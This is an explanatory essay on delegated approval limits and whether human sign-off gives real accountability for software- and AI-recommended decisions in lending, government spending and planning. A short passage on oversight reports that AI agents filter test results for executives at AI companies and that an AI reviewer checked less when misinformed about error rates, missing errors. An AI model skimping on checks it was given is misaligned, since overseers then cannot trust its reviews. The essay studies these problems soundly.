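# Do Delegated Approval Limits Provide Real Accountability for Automated and AI-Recommended Decisions?

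## How approval limits work and what accountability requires

A delegated approval limit is the largest commitment that someone in a given role may approve on an organisation's behalf without asking anyone more senior. A team leader at a bank, for instance, might be allowed to approve loans of up to £250,000. Most large organisations keep a table of these limits, usually called something like a "schedule of delegated authority" or "scheme of delegation". The table spares senior people the small decisions and lets the organisation work out afterwards whose decision something was.

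In lending, insurance and public administration, software now does much of the work behind these approvals. It may assemble the case and recommend a decision, and many organisations let it decide the smallest cases without human involvement. The limits mostly come from an older arrangement, in which a junior colleague prepared the file and a senior one signed it. Whether the signature still makes anyone accountable for the decision depends on how the limits work and what accountability requires.

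### Who grants a limit, and what happens above it

The shop "floor limit" is an early and simple form of approval limit. When shops took card payments by pressing the card onto a paper slip, the person at the till could accept small purchases but had to call for approval of larger ones. With a floor limit of $30, a purchase of $29.99 needed no call, but one of $30 required a call to the bank that issued the card. Smaller purchases could still be fraudulent, but calls took time, and below some amount the fraud they might prevent wasn't worth the queue. Once card terminals could request approval electronically, checking took very little time or money, so shops began to check very small purchases too, and floor limits mattered much less. The level of a limit therefore depends on the time and money needed for checking as well as the risk of not checking, and a manager's review has not become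 quick and easy in the way that card authorisation has.

Larger organisations use delegated authority, which is power to commit the organisation that a higher body has passed to a named role, within stated limits. British public spending is a useful example because the government publishes the rules. Parliament expects the finance ministry, HM Treasury, to control what departments spend. According to *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), by the Office for Value for Money, a unit inside the Treasury, departments once needed Treasury consent for every line of expenditure, and the Treasury later introduced limits for efficiency. In November 2025 the main limits for day-to-day spending ran from £15 million for the Treasury's own department to £800 million for the Ministry of Defence. The Treasury has since raised most of them. It told "accounting officers" (the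 top official in each department, who answers personally to Parliament for its use of money) that they would now carry more of the responsibility, in a letter titled *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026).

Each limit is set out in a letter, and HM Treasury's *Novel contentious or repercussive spending* (2026) lists the standard terms as a clear description of each item, how far the delegation extends, the legal authority and budget behind it, and arrangements for a yearly review. The accounting officer then decides how much of this power each manager gets. The department also writes similar letters to the public bodies beneath it, which generally may not receive more power than the department holds. If a letter does not mention a kind of spending, the recipient has no power over it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex D Delegation letter Review*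 sets the delegation at nil in that case.

A case above the limit goes to whoever holds the larger power and waits for their decision. The Treasury gives its consent in writing, and a department may not treat silence as agreement. Departments must compare the limit with a project's whole-life cost, using the top of the range if the final amount is uncertain. If two limits could apply, the lower one does. If costs rise past the limit after approval, the department must seek consent for the entire sum. Without these rules, a department could stay under almost any limit by counting one year at a time. Spending outside the limit is "irregular", and the Treasury will approve it after the fact only if it would have agreed beforehand.

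A limit set too low can overload the people who review decisions above it. In 2023-24 the housing ministry had a limit of £10 million, so 94% of its activity went to the Treasury for approval, which often added six weeks or more to a decision. The Office for Value for Money found no evidence that the extra control had added any value.

Nearly all such schemes also bar the person who proposes a decision from approving it. A loan officer who has spent three weeks courting a borrower wants the loan to go through, and may earn a bonus if it does. Even a scrupulous officer will struggle to spot errors in their own calculations. A second person with no stake in the deal is more likely to catch them, and fraud then requires two people instead of one. The underlying duty appears in the European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2020 guidelines on lending in the EU. As reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity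 and impartiality in credit decision-making*, the guidelines require lenders to deal with conflicts of interest and keep effective oversight of the people who grant credit. In this report, the recommender is the person or system that prepares the decision and proposes an answer, and the approver is the person who must consent before the decision takes effect.

### Limits that are not in money

An approval band is the range of decisions that people of a given rank may approve. Bands are usually defined by an amount of money, because anyone can read the amount in the document, but many use other measures.

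The Treasury never delegates approval of some spending, whatever the amount. This includes spending that is novel (new for that body), contentious, or "repercussive", meaning it could set a precedent or create costs elsewhere in government. A small compensation payment may be repercussive if it invites a thousand similar claims. Other limits have been based on the number of staff affected. Until the recent reforms, a department needed central approval to let more than 20 staff go at once. Limits can also be based on risk. The Government Digital Service received about 2,400 technology spending cases between January and October 2025, sorted them by level of risk, and left the lower-risk ones to teams inside departments. A lender can do the same with a credit score, sending a weak borrower's application to a more senior person than a strong borrower's application for the same sum.

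In October 2026, English town planning replaced one non-monetary scheme of approval limits with another. Until then, each council wrote its own rules about which applications its professional planning officers could decide and which went to a committee of elected councillors. Officers generally decided minor applications and those that drew no public objections, so a neighbour's complaint could help send a case to committee. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) reports that officers made 96% of decisions in the second quarter of 2024, up from 75% in 2000.

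The UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026) replaced these local schemes with a national one. Officers must now decide applications for house extensions and similar work, and for developments of one to nine homes on less than half a hectare. Larger applications may go to the committee only if one nominated officer and one nominated councillor agree that the case raises significant issues. Neither objections nor size is in itself a ground for referral, so an application for 600 homes stays with an officer unless those two people agree to refer it. Applications in which the council, a councillor or a member of staff has an interest follow a separate route, under which even a house extension can go to the committee. Escalation can therefore be automatic, as with the floor limit, or depend on someone's judgement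 that a case deserves a second look.

During the EBA's consultation on its draft guidelines, a respondent objected to capping the number of credit decisions a person could make under delegated authority. According to the EBA's *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, the respondent argued that a cap would slow service to clients without indicating the quality of the staff. Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*, which reproduces the guidelines, mentions limits on the size of delegated approvals and on how long the authority lasts. The concern about service was reasonable, but a limit on size doesn't stop an approver's workload from growing, and software can make recommendations much faster than a person can read them.

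### How software meets a band

In the most familiar arrangement, software recommends a decision and a person approves it. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis et al., 2022), a guide from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, describes a typical system for loans. A learning algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment in the past transactions of customers who did and did not repay. The resulting model estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment, and the system uses that estimate to work out who should get a loan. If the result goes to someone who may refuse it, the software is a recommender, like a junior colleague who submits a file for approval.

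Below the lowest human limit there may be an automatic band, where the software decides and no person sees the case. Caetano and colleagues compare this with the ordinary flow of authority from the board to management to front-line staff, who apply the rules and use their discretion where the rules don't settle a case. In the automated version, developers and their systems replace the front line, and the discretion disappears. Caetano and colleagues also point out that an algorithm is not a legal subject, so nobody can delegate authority to it in the legal sense. Instead, a person or committee with authority has agreed in advance to accept whatever the software decides below a certain size. In its guidelines, the EBA partly recognises this by asking lenders to state the powers and limitations of any automated models alongside those of each human decision-maker.

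The case where software produces the figure that selects the approver is easier to overlook. Suppose a lender sets its bands by risk score, and a program calculates the score. If the program underrates a borrower's risk, it is likely both to recommend a bad loan and to send that loan to a more junior approver, or to nobody. The person best placed to catch the error then doesn't review the loan. The same problem can arise when bands are set in money. The whole-life cost of a government project is a forecast, so a program that makes the forecast will sometimes determine who has to sign. Likewise, if an approver's limit is £250,000 and a borrower asks for £260,000, software that proposes £245,000 instead changes who approves the loan.

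A single system can do all of these things in the same afternoon, but they require different remedies because making approvers more careful does not help with cases that never reach them.

### What accountability requires

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens offered this narrow definition because he thought the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In everyday use it means something like decent and open management, which is too vague for judging whether a signature provides accountability.

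The forum can be a manager, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist, but it has to be a specific person or body. The obligation can be informal. Bovens is firmest about consequences. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The sanction doesn't have to be applied every time, and the forum doesn't have to impose it. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone but can expose a failure and leave the rest to others. Consequences can include a fine, a ruined reputation or a forum's veto over the decision.

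Accountability is easily confused with responsibility, legal liability and oversight. *Responsibility* means being in charge of a task or having caused something. A manager can be responsible for loans for ten years without anyone asking about a single one. Bovens (2007) notes in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch has separate words for responsibility (*verantwoordelijkheid*) and giving an account (*verantwoording*). *Legal liability* is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty. A company may have to compensate a customer, and its insurer may pay, while the employee who made the decision never explains it. *Oversight* is the power to watch a decision and step in. An approver who stops a bad loan exercises oversight. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past decisions, so the same approver is accountable only if someone can later question them about the loans they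 approved.

An approver therefore has both roles in the accountability relationship. The approver is a kind of forum for a human recommender, able to ask why the figures look odd and to block the proposal. The approver is also an actor who must explain to the organisation what they approved. If software replaces the human recommender, most of the first relationship disappears, because a program may print out reasons but has no obligation to give them and no career at stake. Any account has to come from people, and the approver is the person named on the decision.

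The position of British accounting officers illustrates all the parts of accountability. They must be ready to defend their judgement that spending had proper authority, both to auditors and to the Public Accounts Committee, the parliamentary committee that examines public spending. Auditors who reject the argument can qualify the accounts, and the committee can call the official to a public hearing. An accounting officer can't justify contentious spending as proper simply by pointing to the Treasury's consent. The approval limit itself only identifies the official who must explain the spending, and the auditors and the committee provide the rest of the accountability.

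Adding approvers can weaken accountability. Eight linked technology programmes at the UK tax authority went through up to 40 approval and assurance points with the centre of government. The Office for Value for Money concluded that overlapping controls of this sort had diluted accountability, because Parliament could no longer tell who had taken the final decision or when.

### An invented lender

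The following example uses a hypothetical lender and invented figures. The lender's software makes 10,000 loan recommendations a month, and the size of the loan determines who decides.

| Size of loan | Recommendations a month | Average loan | Who decides |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Up to £25,000 | 9,000 | £8,000 | Software alone |
| Above £25,000, up to £250,000 | 900 | £80,000 | Three team leaders |
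| Above £250,000 | 100 | £400,000 | Head of credit |

If the team leaders share the work equally, each has 300 cases a month, or about 14 every working day. The head of credit has about five a day.

Suppose a team leader approves one of the £80,000 loans and the borrower stops paying a year later. The signature counts as accountability only if a particular person or body, perhaps the head of credit or the internal auditors, can question the team leader about the approval. Answering "the system recommended it" would not be enough, because Bovens's actor has to justify their own conduct, which here means explaining what they read, what they checked, and why they did not refuse. The questioner must know enough about the loan to tell a good answer from a poor one, and a poor answer must be able to have consequences for the team leader, such as a lower approval limit. The team leader must also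 have been able to refuse the loan. The right to decide (formal authority) does not guarantee this without effective control over the decision (real authority).

Signatures alone do not show whether approvers examined what they signed. In 2024 the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government, received 246 requests to hire temporary staff at more than £1,000 a day, and approved every one. The Office for Value for Money took that as a sign of how capable departments had become. It may well be right, but the total would have been the same if approvers had approved every request without reading it.

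The same conditions apply to the head of credit's signature, and the board or a regulator asks the questions. The head of credit may also have to explain how the team leaders have used their limits, since someone chose those limits and could have lowered them.

The remaining 9,000 loans carry no signature, so when one goes bad there is no approver to question. Small loans like these can add up to as much as large ones. The closest thing to an approver is the group of people who approved the system and set its limit at £25,000. They could explain why they trusted the software with these decisions and what they have done since to check whether they were right, but not why a particular borrower got £8,000.

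## The case that approval limits make someone answer for a decision

Accountants and auditors have the strongest argument for approval limits. They treat limits as part of internal control, the procedures an organisation uses to keep its operations, accounts and legal compliance in order. Their argument holds even if approvers aren't especially wise, as long as a second person has to agree before a loss can grow past a certain point and will have to explain why they agreed.

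### The argument, premise by premise

An approval limit caps the loss from any single decision. A team leader at the invented lender may approve nothing above £250,000, so a single bad loan loses at most about £250,000, whether the cause is carelessness, a bribe or too much faith in the software. This is the strongest part of the case because it holds even if the team leader reads nothing. But the limit doesn't cap total losses. Forty bad loans of £250,000 lose £10 million, so the lender also needs a limit on how much each person can approve in a month.

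Above the automatic band, a limit also brings in a second person. If the recommender makes a serious mistake in one file out of 50 and the approver catches half of these mistakes, only one file in 100 goes through with a serious mistake. To do this, the approver needs some way of seeing what the recommender missed. Someone who reads only the software's summary will probably overlook whatever the software overlooked, and will catch far fewer than half.

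Approval limits also direct senior people's time to the largest decisions. The head of credit reviews 100 loans a month, which cover £40 million of lending if they are the largest loans but only £800,000 if they are the smallest. Defenders of limits assume that the amount of money is a fair guide to the possible harm, which their critics dispute.

The same reasoning can set the lowest limit. Suppose 2% of recommendations are bad, a reviewer catches half of the bad ones, and each catch saves half the value of the loan. Review then saves an average of 0.5% of a loan's value (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is £400 on a loan of £80,000 and £40 on a loan of £8,000. If a review costs £50 in staff time, it pays for itself on loans above £10,000. The lender lets the software decide alone on loans up to £25,000, which is too high on these invented figures.

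The last premise is that a named approver has a reason to check a decision if they expect an auditor to ask what they checked and can't answer by blaming the software. Defenders expect most of the benefit to come before anything goes wrong, as approvers read more carefully and refuse more often. Unlike the case for the cap, this is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs evidence on how often approvers catch mistakes.

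### Why organisations separate proposing from approving

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) supplied much of the theory in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They asked how organisations survive when the people who make the decisions don't bear most of the gains and losses, a question that had bothered writers on corporations since Adam Smith. When a factory fails, the shareholders lose money, but the manager who proposed it may already have moved to another company.

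Their answer depends on dividing a decision into steps and giving the steps to different people. Applied to one of the lender's mid-sized loans, the steps look like this:

| Step | What it means | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Drawing up a proposal | Software recommends a loan of £80,000 |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | A team leader approves or refuses |
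| Implementation | Carrying out the decision | Software releases the money |
| Monitoring | Measuring how well the decision-makers did and rewarding them accordingly | The head of credit compares approvals with later defaults |

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that organisations whose managers don't bear the financial results will keep management and control apart. The separation applies to each decision, so a person may propose some decisions and approve others, but nobody should have exclusive power to do both for the same decision.

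Some organisations don't need separate approvers. If one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, it is cheaper to let them make every decision and also own the business. A shopkeeper who lends out their own savings needs no approver, because they bear the loss on a bad loan. In large organisations, the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people and is hard to pass on, so the people who know most about a decision propose it and carry it out. Control has to be spread out too, because nobody at the top knows enough to judge every proposal. This is a reason to have several ranks of approver instead of sending everything to the board.

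An AI recommender takes over initiating decisions, and often implementing them too. It is an extreme case of the decision-maker Fama and Jensen worried about, because it bears none of the losses and no bonus or dismissal can change that. So the case for having a separate person ratify its proposals seems stronger than it was with a human recommender.

Ratification becomes harder, however. Fama and Jensen expected control to rest with people who had the knowledge to exercise it. If the software has processed three years of a borrower's transactions and the team leader sees one page, the team leader ratifies the decision without most of that knowledge. Monitoring can fail in a similar way. If the head of credit judges the software by default figures that the same software compiles, one system is doing both management and control. In the automatic band, the software handles everything except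 monitoring, so the separation depends entirely on someone checking the results afterwards.

Fama and Jensen argue that large companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits all separate management from control, and that competition would have eliminated them if the costs of doing so outweighed the benefits. Their survival is decent evidence that approvers are worth having in general, but much weaker evidence for any particular layer of approvers, since a profitable company can carry a useless layer for years. The theory also covers only private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, and a government department doesn't go out of business because its approval system is bad.

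### Standards built on this argument

American federal agencies work under a rulebook known as the Green Book, written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In the 2014 edition, GAO told managers to divide the authorising, processing and reviewing of a transaction among different people, and to let only people acting within their authority approve it. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) replaced that edition from fiscal year 2026 and puts more emphasis on preventive controls, which stop a bad payment before the money leaves. Approval is a preventive control, whereas an audit finds the bad payment later.

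Many companies use the framework of COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to software that drafts, forecasts and posts entries in the accounts. This guidance is relevant to all kinds of entity, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), but companies are not legally required to follow it.

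COSO wants every AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for what it does. It tells companies to define by role who may post transactions, and to stop the people who configure a system from approving its output. It also says reviewers should treat that output as a claim that needs evidence. Where a mistake could have serious business or legal effects, COSO suggests keeping the AI's help separate from the authoritative decision.

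One of COSO's examples is an AI agent that matches entries in the accounts. The agent posts a match by itself only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. The threshold is in effect the agent's approval limit, and COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which more and more transactions bypass people. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a record of the change and a check on a sample of later matches. The people who approve a change can therefore answer for it later.

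COSO also distinguishes two kinds of approval that would look identical in a list of signatures. A manager may approve a posting after looking only at the AI's output, or may first redo the match for every item or for a sample. COSO counts only the first as reliance on AI. If a company relies on AI in its financial reporting controls, COSO expects it to keep evidence about the AI itself, including the model version and configuration. This rule is sensible, and it weakens the simple argument for limits, because an approver who has seen only the AI's output adds a name to the decision but little independent checking.

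Even a careful approver can review only what is submitted for approval. In another of COSO's examples, a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, and an AI process stops recording the monthly expense. No approver can catch the omission, because there is no entry to approve. The accounting team finds it by comparing the month's figures with what it expected, which is monitoring in Fama and Jensen's terms.

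Amazon may have applied the same thinking to software in March 2026. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. It also reports the company's denial, and Amazon's own statement called reports of new approval requirements false. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That phrase could mean many things besides senior sign-off, so the rule remains unconfirmed and is not evidence that companies are adopting such limits.

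Amazon said that in the one outage that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. By that account, Amazon lacked a cap on how much damage one change could do.

### A named manager for each area

British financial regulation comes closest to making the last premise law. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other regulated financial firms. Firms must tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure, because Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had acted properly.

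The duty covers an area of the business, including decisions that nobody signed. If the invented lender were British, the senior manager responsible for lending might have to explain the 9,000 small loans that the software makes each month. The manager could truthfully say that they never saw a particular loan, but that would not answer the regulator's questions. The regulator would want to know how the manager had tested the software, who was watching its results and what the manager did when those results got worse.

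Regulators have rarely penalised senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over an attempt to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the retail bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, after which many customers lost access to their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised the project's supplier properly, and that the bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An approver who accepts a recommendation without checking whether it is sound makes much the same mistake.

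Neither case concerned a loan or claim that software had recommended. Defenders of the regime can reply that there are few cases to punish because the duty makes managers more careful. Weak enforcement would also produce few cases, so we can't tell from the number of fines which explanation is right.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it planned no new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. Until it does, the regime clearly requires managers to answer for that AI but is much less clear about what would count as a good answer.

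### What approvers cost: an experiment in Punjab

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat studied what an approver costs, which neither the standards nor the regime measures. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and studied about 600 officers in 26 districts who bought everyday goods, such as paper, for public offices. Normally a monitor from a separate accounts office had to approve the paperwork before the government paid a bill. The monitor could ask for more documents or delay the payment.

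The researchers randomly assigned officers to receive more autonomy, bonuses for good value, both, or neither. Officers with more autonomy could spend some petty cash without the monitor's prior approval, which amounts to raising their approval limit. The monitor also could not demand documents from them beyond an agreed list.

Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little on average, and worked only where the monitor did not delay. Such delays make it harder to hold officers to account for value for money, because an officer whose results depend on someone else's delays has little reason to try harder.

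The 9% is net of any price increases from officers using their new freedom to take bribes from expensive suppliers. The monitors' approvals therefore added more to prices than they saved by preventing overcharging. At the invented lender, review saved 0.5% of the average loan before staff costs, so delays far less costly than Punjab's would cancel the saving. The price and quality of paper don't show whether an office needed it, and a monitor might have stopped some unnecessary purchases.

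VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the study, concludes that in many places the elaborate system of approval before payment is "probably doing more harm than good". It recommends greater autonomy combined with rigorous audits after the purchase. This advice is in tension with GAO's emphasis on prevention, although GAO sets standards for a different government and for payments much larger than the price of a box of paper.

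A defender of approval limits can accept nearly all of this. The experiment moved some authority from the monitors to the officers, who could still face questions about what they bought. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the experiment is evidence against one kind of ratification but doesn't weaken the case for monitoring. The purchases were also small and routine, and the internal-control argument supports a higher limit for such purchases. The officers who gained authority knew the local suppliers and could lose their jobs. Giving the same authority to software would leave nobody in the officer's position to question.

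This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why the monitors behaved as they did. They were human approvers, separate from the buyers and able to hold up a payment, much as the internal-control argument recommends. Yet they had little reason to care what the government paid for its paper. An approver who lets a bad purchase through may have to explain it, while the cost of a slow approval falls on someone else's budget. For limits to work as their defenders intend, someone also has to ask approvers about the good decisions they delayed.

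## The case that the approver's authority is only nominal

The defence of approval limits assumes that someone who has the right to refuse a decision has some control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists a way to question that assumption by separating formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control). Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

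Rubber-stamping a proposal means approving it without an assessment that could have led to refusal. Aghion and Tirole show that this can be sensible, because an approver who knows little about the options may do better to accept a well-informed proposal than to overrule it and pick something worse. The recommender then has real authority, even though the approver could have refused.

### Why a sensible approver checks less

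In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior makes the final choice. At the invented lender, the software is the subordinate and a team leader is the superior. The projects might be different amounts or terms for the same loan. They look alike until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that an uninformed team leader would rather make no loan than guess.

The model needs only a few quantities:

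- *B* is what the team leader gains from the best option.
- α is the share of *B* that the team leader gets from the recommended option. If the recommender wants exactly what the team leader wants, α is 1.
- *e* is the probability that the recommender finds out what the options are worth.
- *E* is the probability that the team leader finds out. The team leader chooses *E* by deciding how hard to check, at a cost of *g*(*E*).

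A team leader who finds out picks the best option and gains *B*. Otherwise they accept the recommendation, which is worth α*B* if the recommender is informed. If neither of them is informed, there is no loan and no gain. On average, the team leader therefore gets:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

It makes sense to keep checking until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when:

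(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left side is the benefit of knowing over trusting, and *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a little more checking. Suppose that *g*(*E*) = *BE*²/2, so each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. The best level of effort is then simply 1 − α*e*. With α at 0.9, a better recommender has a large effect:

| Chance the recommender is informed (*e*) | Chance the approver is informed (*E*) | Cases where the approver accepts an informed proposal without knowing its worth |
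|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 22.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 81% |

The team leader has the same right to refuse in both rows, but with the better recommender they learn enough to use that right well in only about one case in seven.

This cost function misleadingly makes the cost of checking rise with *B*, so the stake cancels out and the team leader checks large and small loans equally hard. In the general equation, a higher stake means more checking. If the stake doubles and the cost of checking stays the same, effort with the better recommender doubles from 0.145 to 0.29. This supports the defenders of approval limits, who want the most careful checks on the largest decisions. But *B* is the approver's own stake, and a team leader on a fixed salary may have no more to gain from a good £240,000 loan than from a good £60,000 one.

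Aghion and Tirole also find that overload and urgency move real authority to the subordinate. Extra approvers can have the same effect if they share the stake, because each relies on the others to check. With the cost function above and the weaker recommender, two approvers who split the gain would each choose an *E* of about 0.22, so the chance that at least one is informed is 38%, compared with 55% for a single approver. This can reverse if the cost function is steep enough, since two people can then find out much more than one.

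### What changes when the recommender is software

In Aghion and Tirole's original model, light checking has an advantage because a human recommender investigates harder when the boss is less likely to overrule them, since the work is more likely to get them the project they want. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm will overload its managers somewhat, to show subordinates that initiative is worthwhile. Software doesn't work harder when a team leader checks less, so the lender gives up control without gaining any initiative.

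In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model how an organisation chooses whether to give a person or an AI authority over a decision. An organisation that wants the person to keep investigating is more likely to give them that authority and to invest less in making the AI reliable. The model shows that a more reliable AI can lead the person to investigate less, though few organisations would choose worse software to prevent this.

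Software may also give recommendations without showing when it lacks information. Aghion and Tirole's recommender would rather admit to knowing nothing than risk a terrible project, whereas a lending program may produce a recommendation for every application, however little information it has. This difference matters because a team leader normally opens the file after the recommendation arrives, while the equation above assumes that both sides investigate at the same time. If a recommender makes a proposal only when informed, the proposal is evidence that the recommender has investigated. The team leader then needs to compare only *B* with α*B*, and the best effort is 1 − α, or 0.10, whatever *e* is. If the software always recommends something, its proposal does not provide this evidence. Suppose its uninformed recommendations are worth nothing on average and it is informed half the time.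 The team leader's best effort is then 0.55, but one who assumes that the software makes recommendations only when informed will choose 0.10.

An approver's authority also depends on who controls the options. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior can pick any project, but a team leader may see only one proposed loan with buttons to approve or refuse it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction between formal and real authority, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Even a team leader who reads carefully lacks full control if the best loan never appears on the screen.

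AI companies have a version of this problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior people, such as chief executives and safety committees, still decide whether to take consequential steps. But AI agents summarise and filter test results that inform those decisions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Executives can still stop a release, but much of what they know about the model reaches them through other models.

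### Where the model may not fit

Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed superior is powerless only because of the payoffs their model assumes. If some proposals would do real damage, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules those out. A team leader who can't judge whether £80,000 is the right amount to lend can still insist on proof that the borrower exists and has no undisclosed debts. The right to refuse has some force as long as the team leader can verify that evidence.

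The model also fits fraud poorly, because it concerns choices whose merits nobody knows in advance, and everyone knows that an employee shouldn't embezzle. Aghion and Tirole note that in models where the right action is known beforehand, more checking makes the subordinate behave better. Much of internal control exists to prevent fraud, so the case that approvers have only nominal authority is weaker there than for judgements about which loan to make.

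The model also describes non-routine decisions and treats knowledge as all or nothing. A team leader who has read half of a routine file knows something, and may spot a mistake without understanding the whole case. It is also hard to tell who has real authority by counting refusals, because subordinates often hold back proposals they expect to be refused. A superior who rarely refuses anything may therefore still have a lot of influence.

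### Whether checking less is simply efficient

One objection is that perhaps the team leader ought to check less if the software is informed 95% of the time. In the worked example, the better recommender raises the team leader's average gain, after the cost of checking, from 0.60*B* to 0.87*B*. Nobody calls it a failure of accountability that most people don't re-add figures a spreadsheet has already totalled.

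The objection is right within the model, but it is much weaker if mistakes are severe. Suppose the software always recommends something, and an uninformed recommendation loses ten times what a good loan gains. That is plausible in lending, where the lender earns some interest on a good loan but can lose the whole amount on a bad one. With *e* still at 0.95, the best effort rises from 0.145 to 0.645, which is more than the team leader needed with the weaker recommender in the table. But if the team leader personally bears only a tenth of that loss, their best effort is 0.195, so the effort that is efficient for the approver can be far too low for the lender.

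The approver also needs to know α and *e*, and the usual way to learn them is to check. A team leader who examines 300 recommendations and finds no errors can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. If they then stop checking, they won't notice when it rises. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related problem on an AI reviewer that checked another AI's drafts. Nine lookups were enough to check every line of a draft. When told that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true figure was 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when told the truth. It still fixed the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one, so the errors it missed were in lines it didn't look up. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how a wrong belief about *e* can make an otherwise good reviewer miss errors.

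More accurate software can make errors harder to find as well as less common. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. Greater volume can also outweigh the improvement. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Paying approvers more may not make them more attentive. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly raise people's overall accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on AI help.

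Even if light checking is efficient, a team leader who does it can defend their trust in the software but not the particular loan. The people who set the automatic band are in much the same position, but someone who sees the team leader's signature might expect the team leader to be able to defend the loan itself.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Many governments nevertheless rely on human involvement to make automated decisions acceptable. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress officials' discretion to depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely.

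Green argues that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask. They tend to follow an algorithm even when it is wrong, and when they do overrule it, they usually make the decision worse. An agency often buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge the predictions, which is harder than making their own. Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes courts, officials and the public more willing to accept software they would otherwise distrust. If both claims are true, an oversight rule can do harm by helping a flawed system into use and then shifting blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

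One of Green's examples is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Because the court worried about errors and bias, it told judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's worries still apply.

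In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put the system into use.

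Some of Green's evidence doesn't support the idea that approvers have only nominal authority. He reports that American judges frequently overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and so detain more people. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This is a serious failure of oversight by people who clearly have authority. The idea fits police in London much better, because they believed facial-recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. The distinction matters because the police needed to defer less to the software, while the judges may have needed to defer more.

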